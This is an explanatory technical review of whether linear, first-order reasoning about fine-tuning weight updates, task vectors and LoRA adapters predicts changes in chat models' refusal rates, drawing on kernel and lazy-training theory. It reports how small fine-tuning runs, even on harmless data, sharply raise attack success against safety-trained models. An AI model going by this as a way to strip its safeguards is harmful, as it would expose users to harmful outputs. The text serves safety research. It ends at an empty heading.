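# When linear reasoning about weight updates predicts changes in a language model's safety behaviour

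## Weight updates, safety measures and what "linear" means here

A language model computes its answers using billions of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, which changes only the weights. The update, written Δθ, is the vector of weights after fine-tuning minus the vector of weights before. Many AI safety methods do arithmetic with updates. Researchers scale an update, subtract it, add it to the update from another training run, or split it into a part that affects safety and a part that does not, and they expect refusals and harmful answers to change in proportion. This linear reasoning saves compute because it needs no new training run for each question. Whether it gives the right answer depends on the model, the size of the update, what "linear" means, and how one measures safety.

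### Updates, logits and LoRA

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning directly as a search for an update. Given a set of prompts with target answers, the search is for the Δθ that minimises

Σ −log p(answer | prompt; θ₀ + Δθ),

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights. An update from training on one task also goes by the name task vector. A safety vector is an update whose purpose is to carry safe behaviour, usually the weights of a safe model minus those of an unsafe one.

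A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Softmax is strongly nonlinear, so the logits can change linearly with a weight update even when the probabilities don't.

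In LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, each weight matrix changes only by a product of two thin matrices. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, ΔW = (α/r)BA, where r is the small inner dimension and α is a fixed scale. Because the update is this product, any arithmetic on updates has to use the product rather than A and B separately. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) derives the effect of averaging the factors A and B of two adapters instead. With equal weights, each adapter's own product enters at a quarter of its strength rather than a half, and the rest is cross products, B from one adapter times A from the other, that neither training run produced. This error alone can make two updates seem to interfere.

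### Refusals and how to measure them

Chat models decline harmful requests because their developers fine-tune them to. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes refusal training as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. A known side effect is over-refusal, in which the model also learns to associate harmless wording in those queries with refusal, and then declines harmless requests that contain it.

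The most common safety measures are the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, and the attack success rate, which is the share that it answers. Both require a yes-or-no judgement of each answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer 1 if another language model labels it unsafe and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over harmful prompts to get the attack success rate. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) searches for refusal keywords in the answers to 80 prompts. This method is fast but crude. It counted a model without safety training as refusing when the model merely repeated its system prompt.

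A judged harmfulness score has more levels. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5. They report the mean score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that received a 5.

The refusal margin is continuous. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define it as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer, so it is positive when the refusal is more likely. Guo and colleagues compute a similar quantity from the logits at the start of the answer, subtracting the highest logit among a set of compliance tokens from the highest among a set of refusal tokens. For two single tokens at the same position, the softmax denominator cancels and the margin is the difference between their logits, so it is linear in the weight update to the extent that the logits are.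 For longer answers, the cancellation stops after the first differing token, because the model is then conditioning on two different texts.

One weakness of margins is that they depend on which answers or tokens stand for "refusal". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of the words "I can't", which covers about 88% of refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 answers but separates refusals from compliance only moderately well (an AUROC of 0.764, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Another is that the same raw margin means different things in different models, as Park, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. They mainly criticise the yes-or-no measure, though. One attack succeeded 55.0% of the time on a Llama model and 58.3% on a Qwen model, but the calibrated margins before and during the answers differed widely between the two.

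### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Later fine-tuning can undo refusal training quickly. Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. More puzzlingly, one pass over Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat.

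Guo and colleagues found a steeper drop in safety with less data. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, about 25 gradient steps at their settings, raised attack success from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. LoRA training on the same number of examples lowered attack success slightly, to 2.4% and 4.5%, but LoRA training on 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8% in Llama. *RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise reports that ordinary LoRA training on school maths problems weakens refusals substantially, though less than harmful data does.

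Maths problems don't mention refusal, so their topic can't be used to predict how fine-tuning on them will damage a model's refusals. The natural alternative is to look at the weight update and the directions in weight space that refusals depend on. The same applies to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes broadly harmful.

### Five claims under one word

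Let f be an output of the model on some prompt, such as a logit, and let M be any measure of the model's behaviour. People who call fine-tuning "linear" may mean any of the following.

- *Output linearity*: f(θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·Δθ. The last term is the first-order prediction, which multiplies the update by the gradient at the starting weights and ignores all higher terms. Fine-tuning is in the linear regime (also the lazy or kernel regime) if this prediction stays accurate to the end of training. The kernel in question is the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the output gradients on two inputs, which gives how far a training step on one moves the output on the other.
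- *Proportional scaling*: c times the update has c times the effect, so M(θ₀ + cΔθ) − M(θ₀) ≈ c[M(θ₀ + Δθ) − M(θ₀)].
- *Additivity*: two updates together have the sum of their separate effects. The interaction term, the joint effect minus that sum, is then near zero: I = M(θ₀ + Δθ₁ + Δθ₂) − M(θ₀ + Δθ₁) − M(θ₀ + Δθ₂) + M(θ₀).
- *No loss barrier*: along the straight line between two models the loss does not rise appreciably. The usual name is linear mode connectivity. *BUMP* (2026), following Frankle and colleagues, defines the barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the mean of the two end losses.
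- *Straight weight path*: during training the weights move in one fixed direction at a steady rate, θ(t) ≈ θ₀ + tv.

Output linearity is the strongest of these. If it holds for two updates, their multiples and their sum, then the changes in output also scale and add, because multiplying by a fixed gradient is a linear operation. It always holds for a small enough update to a smooth network. Chen and colleagues show, for example, that one gradient step with learning rate η changes the refusal margin by η times an inner product of gradients, plus a remainder of order η². Halving the step halves the leading term and quarters the remainder. No result about a single small step can establish whether a complete fine-tuning run still counts as small.

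A measure can scale proportionally with each of two updates without their effects adding when both are applied. Suppose the measure depends on two weights through their product, uv, and both start at zero. Changing either weight alone has no effect at any scale, so the measure scales perfectly with each update, but changing both moves it. Effects can also add without scaling proportionally, as in u² + v², which is additive across the two weights but curved in each. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) tests additivity without assuming proportional scaling. It applies two LoRA updates to a common base model on a seven-by-seven grid of scales and computes the additive prediction from the logits observed with each update alone, which already include any curvature. The remaining discrepancy therefore reflects interaction between the updates rather than the nonlinearity of either one.

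Some safety measures have no first-order term in the weight update. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines safety as the expected log-probability of the ideal answer and assumes that the starting model is already optimal by that standard. No update can then improve safety, so the gradient is zero, and for small updates the loss of safety is ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output distribution changes, to second order, for a small move in each weight direction. Doubling a small update therefore quadruples the loss of safety, even if every logit responds linearly.

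In that approximation, the interaction between two updates is Δθ₁ᵀFΔθ₂. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026) gives the same cross-term for a training loss, with the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) in place of F. The term is zero when the updates are orthogonal with respect to the matrix used (F or the Hessian), which is not the same as being at right angles in weight space.

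*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which linearity implies that there is no loss barrier between two models. The loss on the line between them never exceeds the loss at its ends if the two models have equal loss, the loss is convex in the output, and the internal features of the interpolated model equal the interpolation of the two models' features.

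A barrier of zero describes only average loss on one dataset, so it does not show how safety behaviour changes along the line. Two models could have flat loss on maths problems all along the line between them while their refusals change anywhere on it, even as abruptly as the step-like fall in safety that Peng and colleagues found under random weight changes. The definition also suits safety poorly because a safe and an unsafe model at the two ends differ by design. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) cautions that the mean of the ends can mislead when they perform very differently. If the loss climbs in a straight line from 0 to 2, the formula returns a barrier of 1 even though there is no bump.

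Zhou and colleagues also connect their feature linearity to weight disentanglement, the property that each update changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. If a conjecture they do not prove holds, the output under several updates is a sum of separate terms, one for each update, plus a constant. Disentanglement also requires each term to stay unchanged on the other tasks' inputs, and they say that disentanglement follows only roughly. Disentangled updates would combine without interfering, but each could still have a highly nonlinear effect on its own task's inputs. Their evidence comes from image models and T5 text models on ordinary tasks and does not cover refusals.

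Unlike the other senses of "linear", a straight weight path describes how the weights change during training, not how the model responds to the change. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. Under reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, over 70% of weights had an R² above 0.7 (1 would be a perfect line). Under supervised fine-tuning, which most of the safety experiments above used, the R² values centred on about 0.4.

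Even a perfectly straight path would not guarantee linear outputs. If a layer's weights and its inputs both change linearly in time, their product contains a term in t². Wang and colleagues found that term negligible in their runs, but a straight path does not imply this. Linear outputs don't guarantee a straight path either, because a network that obeys its first-order expansion exactly can still learn some directions faster than others, which bends its path. Methods that rescale a finished update don't need a straight path, since they use the line between the initial and final weights even if training took a different route.

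### Two updates that add in one measure and not in another

Suppose a model either refuses a harmful prompt or complies with it. Its refusal probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the refusal margin. The margin starts at 4, and each of two updates lowers it by 2.5 on its own and by 5 when combined with the other.

| | Refusal margin | Refusal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.0 | 0.98 |
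| After either update alone | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| After both | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Sum of separate effects | −5.0 | −0.33 |
| Joint effect | −5.0 | −0.71 |
| Interaction term | 0 | −0.38 |

The updates' effects on the margin add exactly. But together the updates reduce the probability of refusal by more than twice the sum of their separate reductions. This probability is also the expected refusal rate for this prompt when the model samples its answers. A tester who saw only the rate might conclude that the two updates reinforce each other inside the network, although all the nonlinearity comes from converting the margin to a probability. If the model always gives the more likely answer, neither update alone changes the refusal rate, but the two together reduce it from 100% to zero.

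The sign of the interaction depends on the prompt's initial margin. With an initial margin of 1 and the same two updates, the refusal probability falls from 0.73 to 0.18 after either one alone and to 0.02 after both. The separate drops sum to 1.10, more than any probability could fall, while the joint drop is 0.71, so the updates seem to weaken each other's effect. A benchmark averages over prompts with different initial margins, so interactions of both signs can partly cancel. A rate that looks additive on one set of prompts may therefore not look additive on another.

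The refusal rate can also miss a real interaction. If the margin starts at 12 and falls by 2 under each update alone but by 7 under both, the interaction term in the margin is −3. Yet the refusal probability never drops below 0.99, and a test of a few hundred prompts would probably not detect the interaction. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* computes its additive prediction by adding effects in the logits and then applying the softmax. It presents this as one chosen way to make additivity measurable, not as a definition independent of the model.

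## Theory: when a network follows its first-order expansion

The theory of the linear regime starts with a formula for a single gradient step, then gives the conditions under which that formula also holds for a whole training run.

### One gradient step

Let f(x; θ) be one output of a network on input x, such as a logit. Suppose that training takes one step on an example x′, with loss ℓ and learning rate η. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is χ∇f(x′; θ₀), where χ = ∂ℓ/∂f is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The update is therefore

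Δθ = −ηχ∇f(x′; θ₀).

Putting this update into the first-order prediction for another input x gives

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀)·Δθ = −ηχK(x, x′),

where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀) is the neural tangent kernel. The factor χ measures how badly the network fits the training example. For the squared loss ½(f − y)² it is just the error, f − y. The kernel determines how much of the correction carries over to x. If K(x, x′) is zero, a small step on x′ leaves the output on x alone, and if it is negative, raising the output on x′ lowers the output on x.

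A real run has many steps, and the gradient can change along the way. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) defines "kernel behaviour" as training in which each step changes the output by about its first-order prediction and the gradient ∇f stays about the same as it was before training. The first condition is easy to meet with a low enough learning rate, which makes every step small, but the second is harder. When both hold, the same kernel applies at every step, and the total change in the output on x is the sum of the terms −ηχK(x, x′) over the run.

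Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient using that gradient's recent history. Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam moves every weight by roughly the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues derive the matching kernel, ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)). This kernel is not symmetric, so training on x′ can affect x more than training on x affects x′. They also cite Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel describes Adam training in general when batches are large. This is less of a problem for arithmetic on finished updates, because the first-order prediction ∇f(x; θ₀)·Δθ has the same form whichever optimiser produced Δθ.

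### Infinitely wide networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the gradient condition holds in one idealised case. They studied fully connected networks whose initial weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, and scaled each layer's weighted sum of n inputs by 1/√n. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, not on the particular weights drawn. It then stays constant during training.

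A simple sum shows where this comes from. Take f = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)/√n, with every weight about 1 in size. To change f by about 1, gradient descent needs to move each weight by only about 1/√n, because n small contributions add up. The first-order expansion drops the products of two changes, ΔaᵢΔbᵢ. Each product is about 1/n in size, so after the division by √n, all n of them add at most about 1/√n to f. With 10,000 terms, that is 1% of the total change. Real networks are more complicated, but Jacot and colleagues describe the same pattern: as width grows, each hidden unit's activation varies less, while the collective variation stays large enough for the lower layers to learn.

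For squared loss, the training dynamics also have an exact solution. The error splits into components, each of which shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel.

None of this transfers directly to a chat model, because the kernel changes during training at finite width and fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones.

### Scale matters more than width

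Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that laziness comes from a model's scale and can occur at any width. A model with two weights, f = ab, illustrates this. Its gradient is (b, a), so the first-order prediction for a change in f is bΔa + aΔb. This omits one term of the actual change, ΔaΔb.

| | Start at a = b = 10, add 0.1 to each | Start at a = b = 1, add 1 to each |
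|---|---|---|
| First-order prediction | 2.00 | 2 |
| True change in f | 2.01 | 3 |
| Missing term, ΔaΔb | 0.01 | 1 |
| Gradient before and after | (10, 10) and (10.1, 10.1) | (1, 1) and (2, 2) |
| Kernel, a² + b² | 200 and 204.02 | 2 and 8 |

The prediction is 2 in both cases. It is within half a percent of the true change when the weights are large, but misses a third of the change when they are small. If Δa and Δb are counted as two separate updates, the missing term is also their interaction term. Splitting the small-weight move into a thousand steps would make each step almost linear, but the gradient would grow from one step to the next, so the total change would still be 3 rather than the predicted 2.

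The criterion that Chizat and colleagues propose compares how fast the loss falls with how fast the gradient changes. For squared loss it is

κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²,

where y is the target, Df the first derivative and D²f the second. Training is lazy if κ is much smaller than 1. (It can also be lazy when κ is large, so failing the test proves nothing.) In the toy model the second derivative has norm 1 and the squared gradient is a² + b². With a target 2 above the starting output, κ is 2/200 = 0.01 at the large weights and 2/2 = 1 at the small ones. Both models have two weights, so width has nothing to do with the difference.

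Multiplying a model's output by a large number α makes almost any model lazy, provided that the output starts near zero. The weights then move only about 1/α as far, and κ falls in proportion. Chizat and colleagues bound the resulting gap between the network and its linearised version. For squared loss, the bound is proportional to 1/α and to the square of the number of training steps.

Whether a wide network trains lazily also depends on how its output is scaled. In a two-layer network with m hidden units, dividing the output by √m makes training lazy as m grows, but dividing it by m does not.

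In their experiments, image classifiers were less accurate in the lazy regime. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, a widened VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime, and a widened ResNet fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. Both lazy networks did worse than a method built on random features, which reached 84.2%. The ordinary networks' higher accuracy depended on features that changed during training.

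Those networks started from random weights, though. Fine-tuning starts from a model whose outputs may already be close to the targets, which would make the first factor in κ small without any rescaling. This is the best general reason to expect fine-tuning to be lazier than pretraining, and Malladi and colleagues proved a version of the argument.

### Fine-tuning on a task the model nearly solves

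The theory concerns prompt-based fine-tuning. To classify a film review, one appends "It was [MASK]." and has the model choose between "great" and "terrible" for the missing word. This makes the task resemble the fill-in-the-blank problems of pretraining. The usual alternative at the time was to add a new, untrained classification layer on top of the model.

Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if χ goes to zero on every example as the pretrained model gets wider, which means that an infinitely wide pretrained model would solve the task before any fine-tuning. For natural tasks, they prove that prompt-based fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour in the infinite-width limit, under technical conditions that transformers can satisfy. The model needs to change only slightly, so its gradients change little. With a new random classification layer, a task cannot be natural, because χ does not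 go to zero at the start of training.

The theory was tested on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in masked words, using 16 or 64 training examples per label. One test replaced the fine-tuned network with its first-order expansion, computed from the actual update. Linear safety methods rely on the same first-order prediction. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour.

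That count depends on loose, hand-set thresholds. The linearised model passed if it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel had to reach 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, and its average relative change had to stay below 2.0. A method that forecasts refusals to within a few percentage points would need to recover much more than half of the change.

The results mostly fit the theory. With 16 examples per label, kernel regression scored 88.3% on sentiment in film reviews, against 89.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On classifying types of question, it scored 56.0% against 80.3%. The prompt for that second task was little more than a colon, which gave the model little information about the task. The news-topic task fits the theory less well. The kernel solved it consistently, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues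 suggest that a very small learning rate would have kept training in the linear regime, and that the best-performing rate was too large to do so. If so, whether training is lazy depends on the learning rate as well as the model and dataset.

### Penalising distance from the starting weights

The next approach forces the update to stay small. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the training loss, which becomes

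Σ(f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

A larger λ holds the weights closer to where they started. Three constants enter their bounds. E₀ is the size of the initial error over the training set, L is the fastest rate at which the outputs change as the weights move, and L′ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. After training time t, the distance that the weights have moved satisfies

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE₀(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

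The right-hand side levels off at 2LE₀/λ. Without the penalty it would keep growing in proportion to t.

Their main result bounds the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of a linearised network:

gap ≤ b·[t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ], where b = 2L²E₀(4L′E₀/λ + 1).

This bound grows roughly as t² early in training and linearly, with slope b, later. Raising λ reduces the slope, but only down to 2L²E₀, because of the "+1" in b. The "+1" is there because the proof compares a fine-tuned network trained with the penalty to a linearised network trained without it. When λ is very large, the fine-tuned network barely moves while the linearised one keeps fitting the data, so they drift apart even though the fine-tuned network is almost perfectly linear over the distance it moves.

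A stronger penalty (larger λ) tightens the bound for long runs but loosens it for short ones. For example, when E₀, L and L′ all equal 1, raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the bound from 90 to about 28 at t = 10, but raises it from 0.05 to 0.10 at t = 0.1.

For anyone who scales or adds finished updates, the relevant gap is instead the error of the first-order prediction at the weights that training reached. By the standard Taylor remainder bound, this error is at most ½L′‖θₜ − θ₀‖². Combining this with the distance bound above gives a bound of 2L′L²E₀²/λ², which does not grow with t and shrinks to zero as λ grows. With the constants at 1 and λ = 10, it is 0.02. The penalty is therefore more useful for weight arithmetic than the main theorem suggests.

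All of these bounds require L and L′ to hold throughout the region the weights visit. If they hold within radius r of the start, a penalty of at least λ₀ = 2LE₀/r keeps the weights within that radius forever. With a penalty of half that size, the guarantee lasts only until t ≈ 0.69/λ. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also assume squared loss, a single real-number output for each example, and smooth gradient descent without random batches. Language models output a logit for every token in a large vocabulary and are usually trained with cross-entropy on random batches. The analysis also covers only fine-tuning with the explicit penalty, which most fine-tuning lacks.

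In their experiments, they relaxed several of these assumptions. They trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base with cross-entropy and a version of Adam, and varied λ from 0 to 50.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar task: distance moved | 0.960 | 0.822 | 0.615 | 0.350 | 0.280 |
| Grammar task: gap to linearised model | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
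| Grammar task: accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment task: distance moved | 2.519 | 1.589 | 0.520 | 0.336 | 0.292 |
| Sentiment task: gap to linearised model | 2.79 | 3.40 | 3.22 | 2.30 | 1.71 |
| Sentiment task: accuracy (%) | 91.6 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |

The distance from the starting weights falls steadily as the penalty grows. The gap between a run and its linearised counterpart falls much less, and on the sentiment task it first rises between no penalty and λ = 1. Distance is therefore a poor guide to the gap. Because the gap compares separately trained models, its rise doesn't show that the first-order prediction got worse. Moderate penalties, up to λ = 10, barely change accuracy on these tasks.

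Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to check the smoothness assumption by estimating how fast the network's output changes between pairs of inputs. But the constants in their theorems describe how fast the output changes as the *weights* change, so these estimates don't give their values, and nobody can yet calculate the bound for even this small model.

Finally, they tested whether they could use the kernel to predict fine-tuning results before training. For a network in the linear regime, the kernel's eigenvalues bound the training error, so they computed a condition number (roughly, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, with a small constant added to both) from 32 training examples. On a dataset of Yelp reviews, this computation took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took about 46,000. Datasets with lower condition numbers tended to give higher accuracy, although the datasets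 also differ in difficulty, which could also affect accuracy. The condition number was much less useful for choosing which layers to train. On Yelp, adding a second layer raised it from 274 to 4,167, while accuracy only changed from 88.20% to 88.24%.

### A width condition for transformers

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove a result for transformers that start from pretrained weights. The fine-tuned output of a network of width d equals the first-order prediction plus an error of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times the width. The result requires a learning rate of order 1/d and a "sufficiently large" width. The theorem gives no usable threshold for that width, so we can't use it to determine whether a model 4,096 units wide is wide enough.

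The proof drops the requirement that the pretrained model nearly solves the task. It instead assumes that pretraining starts from random weights and ends within a distance of order 1/√d of them, so pretraining must already have been lazy. This is hard to believe of a capable language model, given how much accuracy the image networks of Chizat and colleagues lost in the lazy regime. The proof also treats the task as regression with a single output and divides attention scores by d, whereas standard transformers divide them by √d.

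Training time also matters. In their analysis, the bound on prediction error has one part that falls as training continues and another, caused by drift in the kernel, that can only grow. The best stopping time balances the two, which is how they explain why a few passes over the data usually suffice.

The first of two corollaries about arithmetic on updates concerns addition. If the function spaces that the kernel generates from two tasks' data are orthogonal, then adding both updates gives the original output plus one term for each task, and each term is zero on the other task's inputs. This property is weight disentanglement, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had studied on CLIP, a model of images and text. Linearity alone makes the effects of the updates add, but the separation between tasks comes from the orthogonality assumption. That assumption amounts to K(x₁, x₂) = 0 for every pair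 of inputs from the two tasks, so training on one task doesn't change the model's outputs on the other.

Sun and Raskutti argue for the assumption by pointing out that updates from different tasks are often nearly orthogonal in weight space, which they found for one of the tasks they tried on GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because under gradient descent in the linear regime, the inner product of two updates is a weighted sum of K(x₁, x₂) over all pairs of training examples. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so two updates can be orthogonal even when individual examples interfere. Sun and Raskutti also found that addition worked for updates that were not orthogonal, which shows that the assumption isn't necessary for addition to work.

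The second corollary concerns subtraction. It defines the "negated" model as the fine-tuned weights minus the update, which is the pretrained model again, so it shows only that fine-tuning reduced the error on its own task. Safety methods often subtract an update from the *starting* weights instead, which moves the model in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, and the corollary doesn't cover that case.

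### LoRA updates are products

LoRA adds a complication, because the weights that training adjusts are the factors B and A, while the network responds to their product. One factor usually starts at random values and the other at zero. Suppose that B starts at a random B₀ and A at zero. After training, the change in the weight matrix is

ΔW = (B₀ + ΔB)ΔA = B₀ΔA + ΔBΔA,

leaving out the fixed scale α/r. An expansion in the factors keeps B₀ΔA and drops ΔBΔA, just as the expansion of ab dropped ΔaΔb. An expansion in ΔW keeps both. A network could therefore respond linearly to the weight change while the prediction based on LoRA's factors fails. When someone reports that LoRA training was or wasn't linear, it is worth checking which expansion they used.

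Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA can have nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. At the start, the gradient with respect to the factor initialised to zero is a random projection of the full gradient, and random projections into enough dimensions approximately preserve inner products. If full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, then LoRA with a large enough inner dimension follows almost the same dynamics. Assuming this for chat models would be risky. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples destroyed much of Llama's safety, while LoRA on the same number slightly improved it. Different learning rates, different optimisers or a departure from the linear regime could explain the difference.

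Adding the factors of two adapters, rather than their products, brings in the cross products described earlier:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁.

Suppose each factor is a single number, with B = 2 and A = 3 in the first adapter and B = 1 and A = −4 in the second. Their products are 6 and −4, which sum to 2. Adding the factors first and then multiplying gives 3 × (−1) = −3, which has the wrong sign. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice. Flipping the signs of both factors in the first adapter leaves its product at 6 and its behaviour unchanged, but multiplying the summed factors now gives (−1) × (−7) = 7.

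Averaging the factors does little harm in one case, when both adapters start from the same B₀ and B hardly moves. B₁ and B₂ are then nearly equal, so averaging the factors gives about B₀(A₁ + A₂)/2, the correct average update. This reasoning does not apply to adapters with different random initializations.

To keep the sum B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ as an adapter, one can place B₁ and B₂ side by side and stack A₁ on top of A₂. The product of the two larger matrices is exactly that sum, though the adapter now has twice the inner dimension. Any remaining interaction between the two updates comes from the network.

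### Refusals in a chat model

The expansion applies directly to a refusal margin between two single tokens. If both logits stay in the linear regime on a given harmful prompt, the effects of two updates on that margin add. For a margin between whole answers, linear logits don't guarantee this, because the softmax denominators don't fully cancel.

The theory gives more support to forecasts about harmless fine-tuning data than about harmful data. With cross-entropy, χ for the correct token's logit is that token's probability minus 1. If a chat model assigns the next token of an ordinary answer a probability of 0.9, χ is −0.1. If it assigns the first token of a compliant answer to a harmful request a probability of 0.001, χ is −0.999, close to the maximum magnitude of 1. Training on harmful answers is then far from natural in the sense of Malladi and colleagues, and the update has to change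 the model's outputs more. Training might still be lazy, but their theorem gives no reason to expect it.

A model can also lose refusals while it stays in the linear regime. In the toy model with large weights, changing each weight by 1% moved the output by 2, and the expansion predicted this almost perfectly. A small update can remove a refusal in the same way if it lines up with a steep gradient of the margin. The theorems bound the error in the predicted change, but the change itself may still be large enough to remove refusals.

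The main bound of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues applies to outputs on the training examples, but someone who fine-tunes a model on school maths wants to know how it will respond to harmful prompts outside the training set. The Taylor bound also applies to such a prompt, with an error of at most ½L′‖Δθ‖², but L′ must then describe how fast the gradient of the refusal margin changes on that prompt. It could be much larger than the value for maths problems, and none of these works estimates it for a chat model.

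One can test the prediction directly by multiplying the actual update by the gradient of the margin on each harmful prompt and comparing the result with the measured change in the margin. The experiments behind these theorems made comparisons of this kind for tasks such as sentiment and grammar, on models much smaller than current chat models. None of them measured refusals.

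## Theory: what first- and second-order terms predict for safety

Two theories from 2026 apply expansions like these to safety, but they differ on the first-order term. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive a first-order formula for how a training step changes the probability of a safe answer. Springer and colleagues assume that the model starts out as safe as it can be by their measure, which makes the first-order term zero. This difference affects any arithmetic on updates, because the effects of small updates scale proportionally and add when there is a first-order term, but generally do neither when that term is zero.

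### The probability of a safe answer

Huang and colleagues define an alignment score as the probability, averaged over prompts, that the model's answer is in a set of acceptable answers. In practice, a judge model decides which answers are acceptable, so the score is the expected safety rate.

The simplest case is an answer of one token. Let p be the total probability of all safe tokens. If fine-tuning changes the logits by a small vector Δz, then

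Δp ≈ p(1 − p)·(q⁺ − q⁻)·Δz,

where q⁺ is the model's distribution over tokens given that the token is safe, and q⁻ is its distribution given that the token is unsafe. The product (q⁺ − q⁻)·Δz is the average rise in the safe tokens' logits minus the average rise in the unsafe tokens' logits. With one token of each kind, it is just the change in the refusal margin.

The factor p(1 − p) comes from the softmax. It equals 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0196 at p = 0.98, so the same small logit change shifts the refusal probability about 13 times as much for a model that refuses half the time as for one that refuses 98% of the time. A model that refuses almost everything therefore looks robust to small updates and becomes more sensitive as its refusals weaken.

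Because the factor p(1 − p) changes as p moves, the formula can fail even when the logits are perfectly linear. In the earlier example, one update lowered the refusal margin from 4 to 1.5. The formula predicts that the refusal probability drops by 0.044, but the actual drop is 0.164. Forecasting the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and converting to a probability at the end is safer, because the first-order change in the log-odds is (q⁺ − q⁻)·Δz, without the factor p(1 − p).

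For longer answers, the formula has a term for every possible beginning of the answer at each position. Each term is weighted by the probability that the model writes that beginning, and p becomes the probability that the answer will turn out safe given that beginning. At every position, the probabilities of all possible beginnings sum to 1, so they can't explain why early tokens matter most. Huang and colleagues use them to explain it because longer beginnings are individually less likely.

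The factor p(1 − p) gives a better explanation. Suppose a model is equally likely to open with a refusal or with compliance, and then sticks to its opening 98% of the time. The factor is 0.25 before the opening and 0.0196 after it. Averaged over the model's answers, the factor can never rise from one position to the next. Guo and colleagues show how much the opening can matter. Without changing the weights, they made two safety-trained Llama models, whose refusals had collapsed after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, start every answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other.

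### Driving and rebound forces

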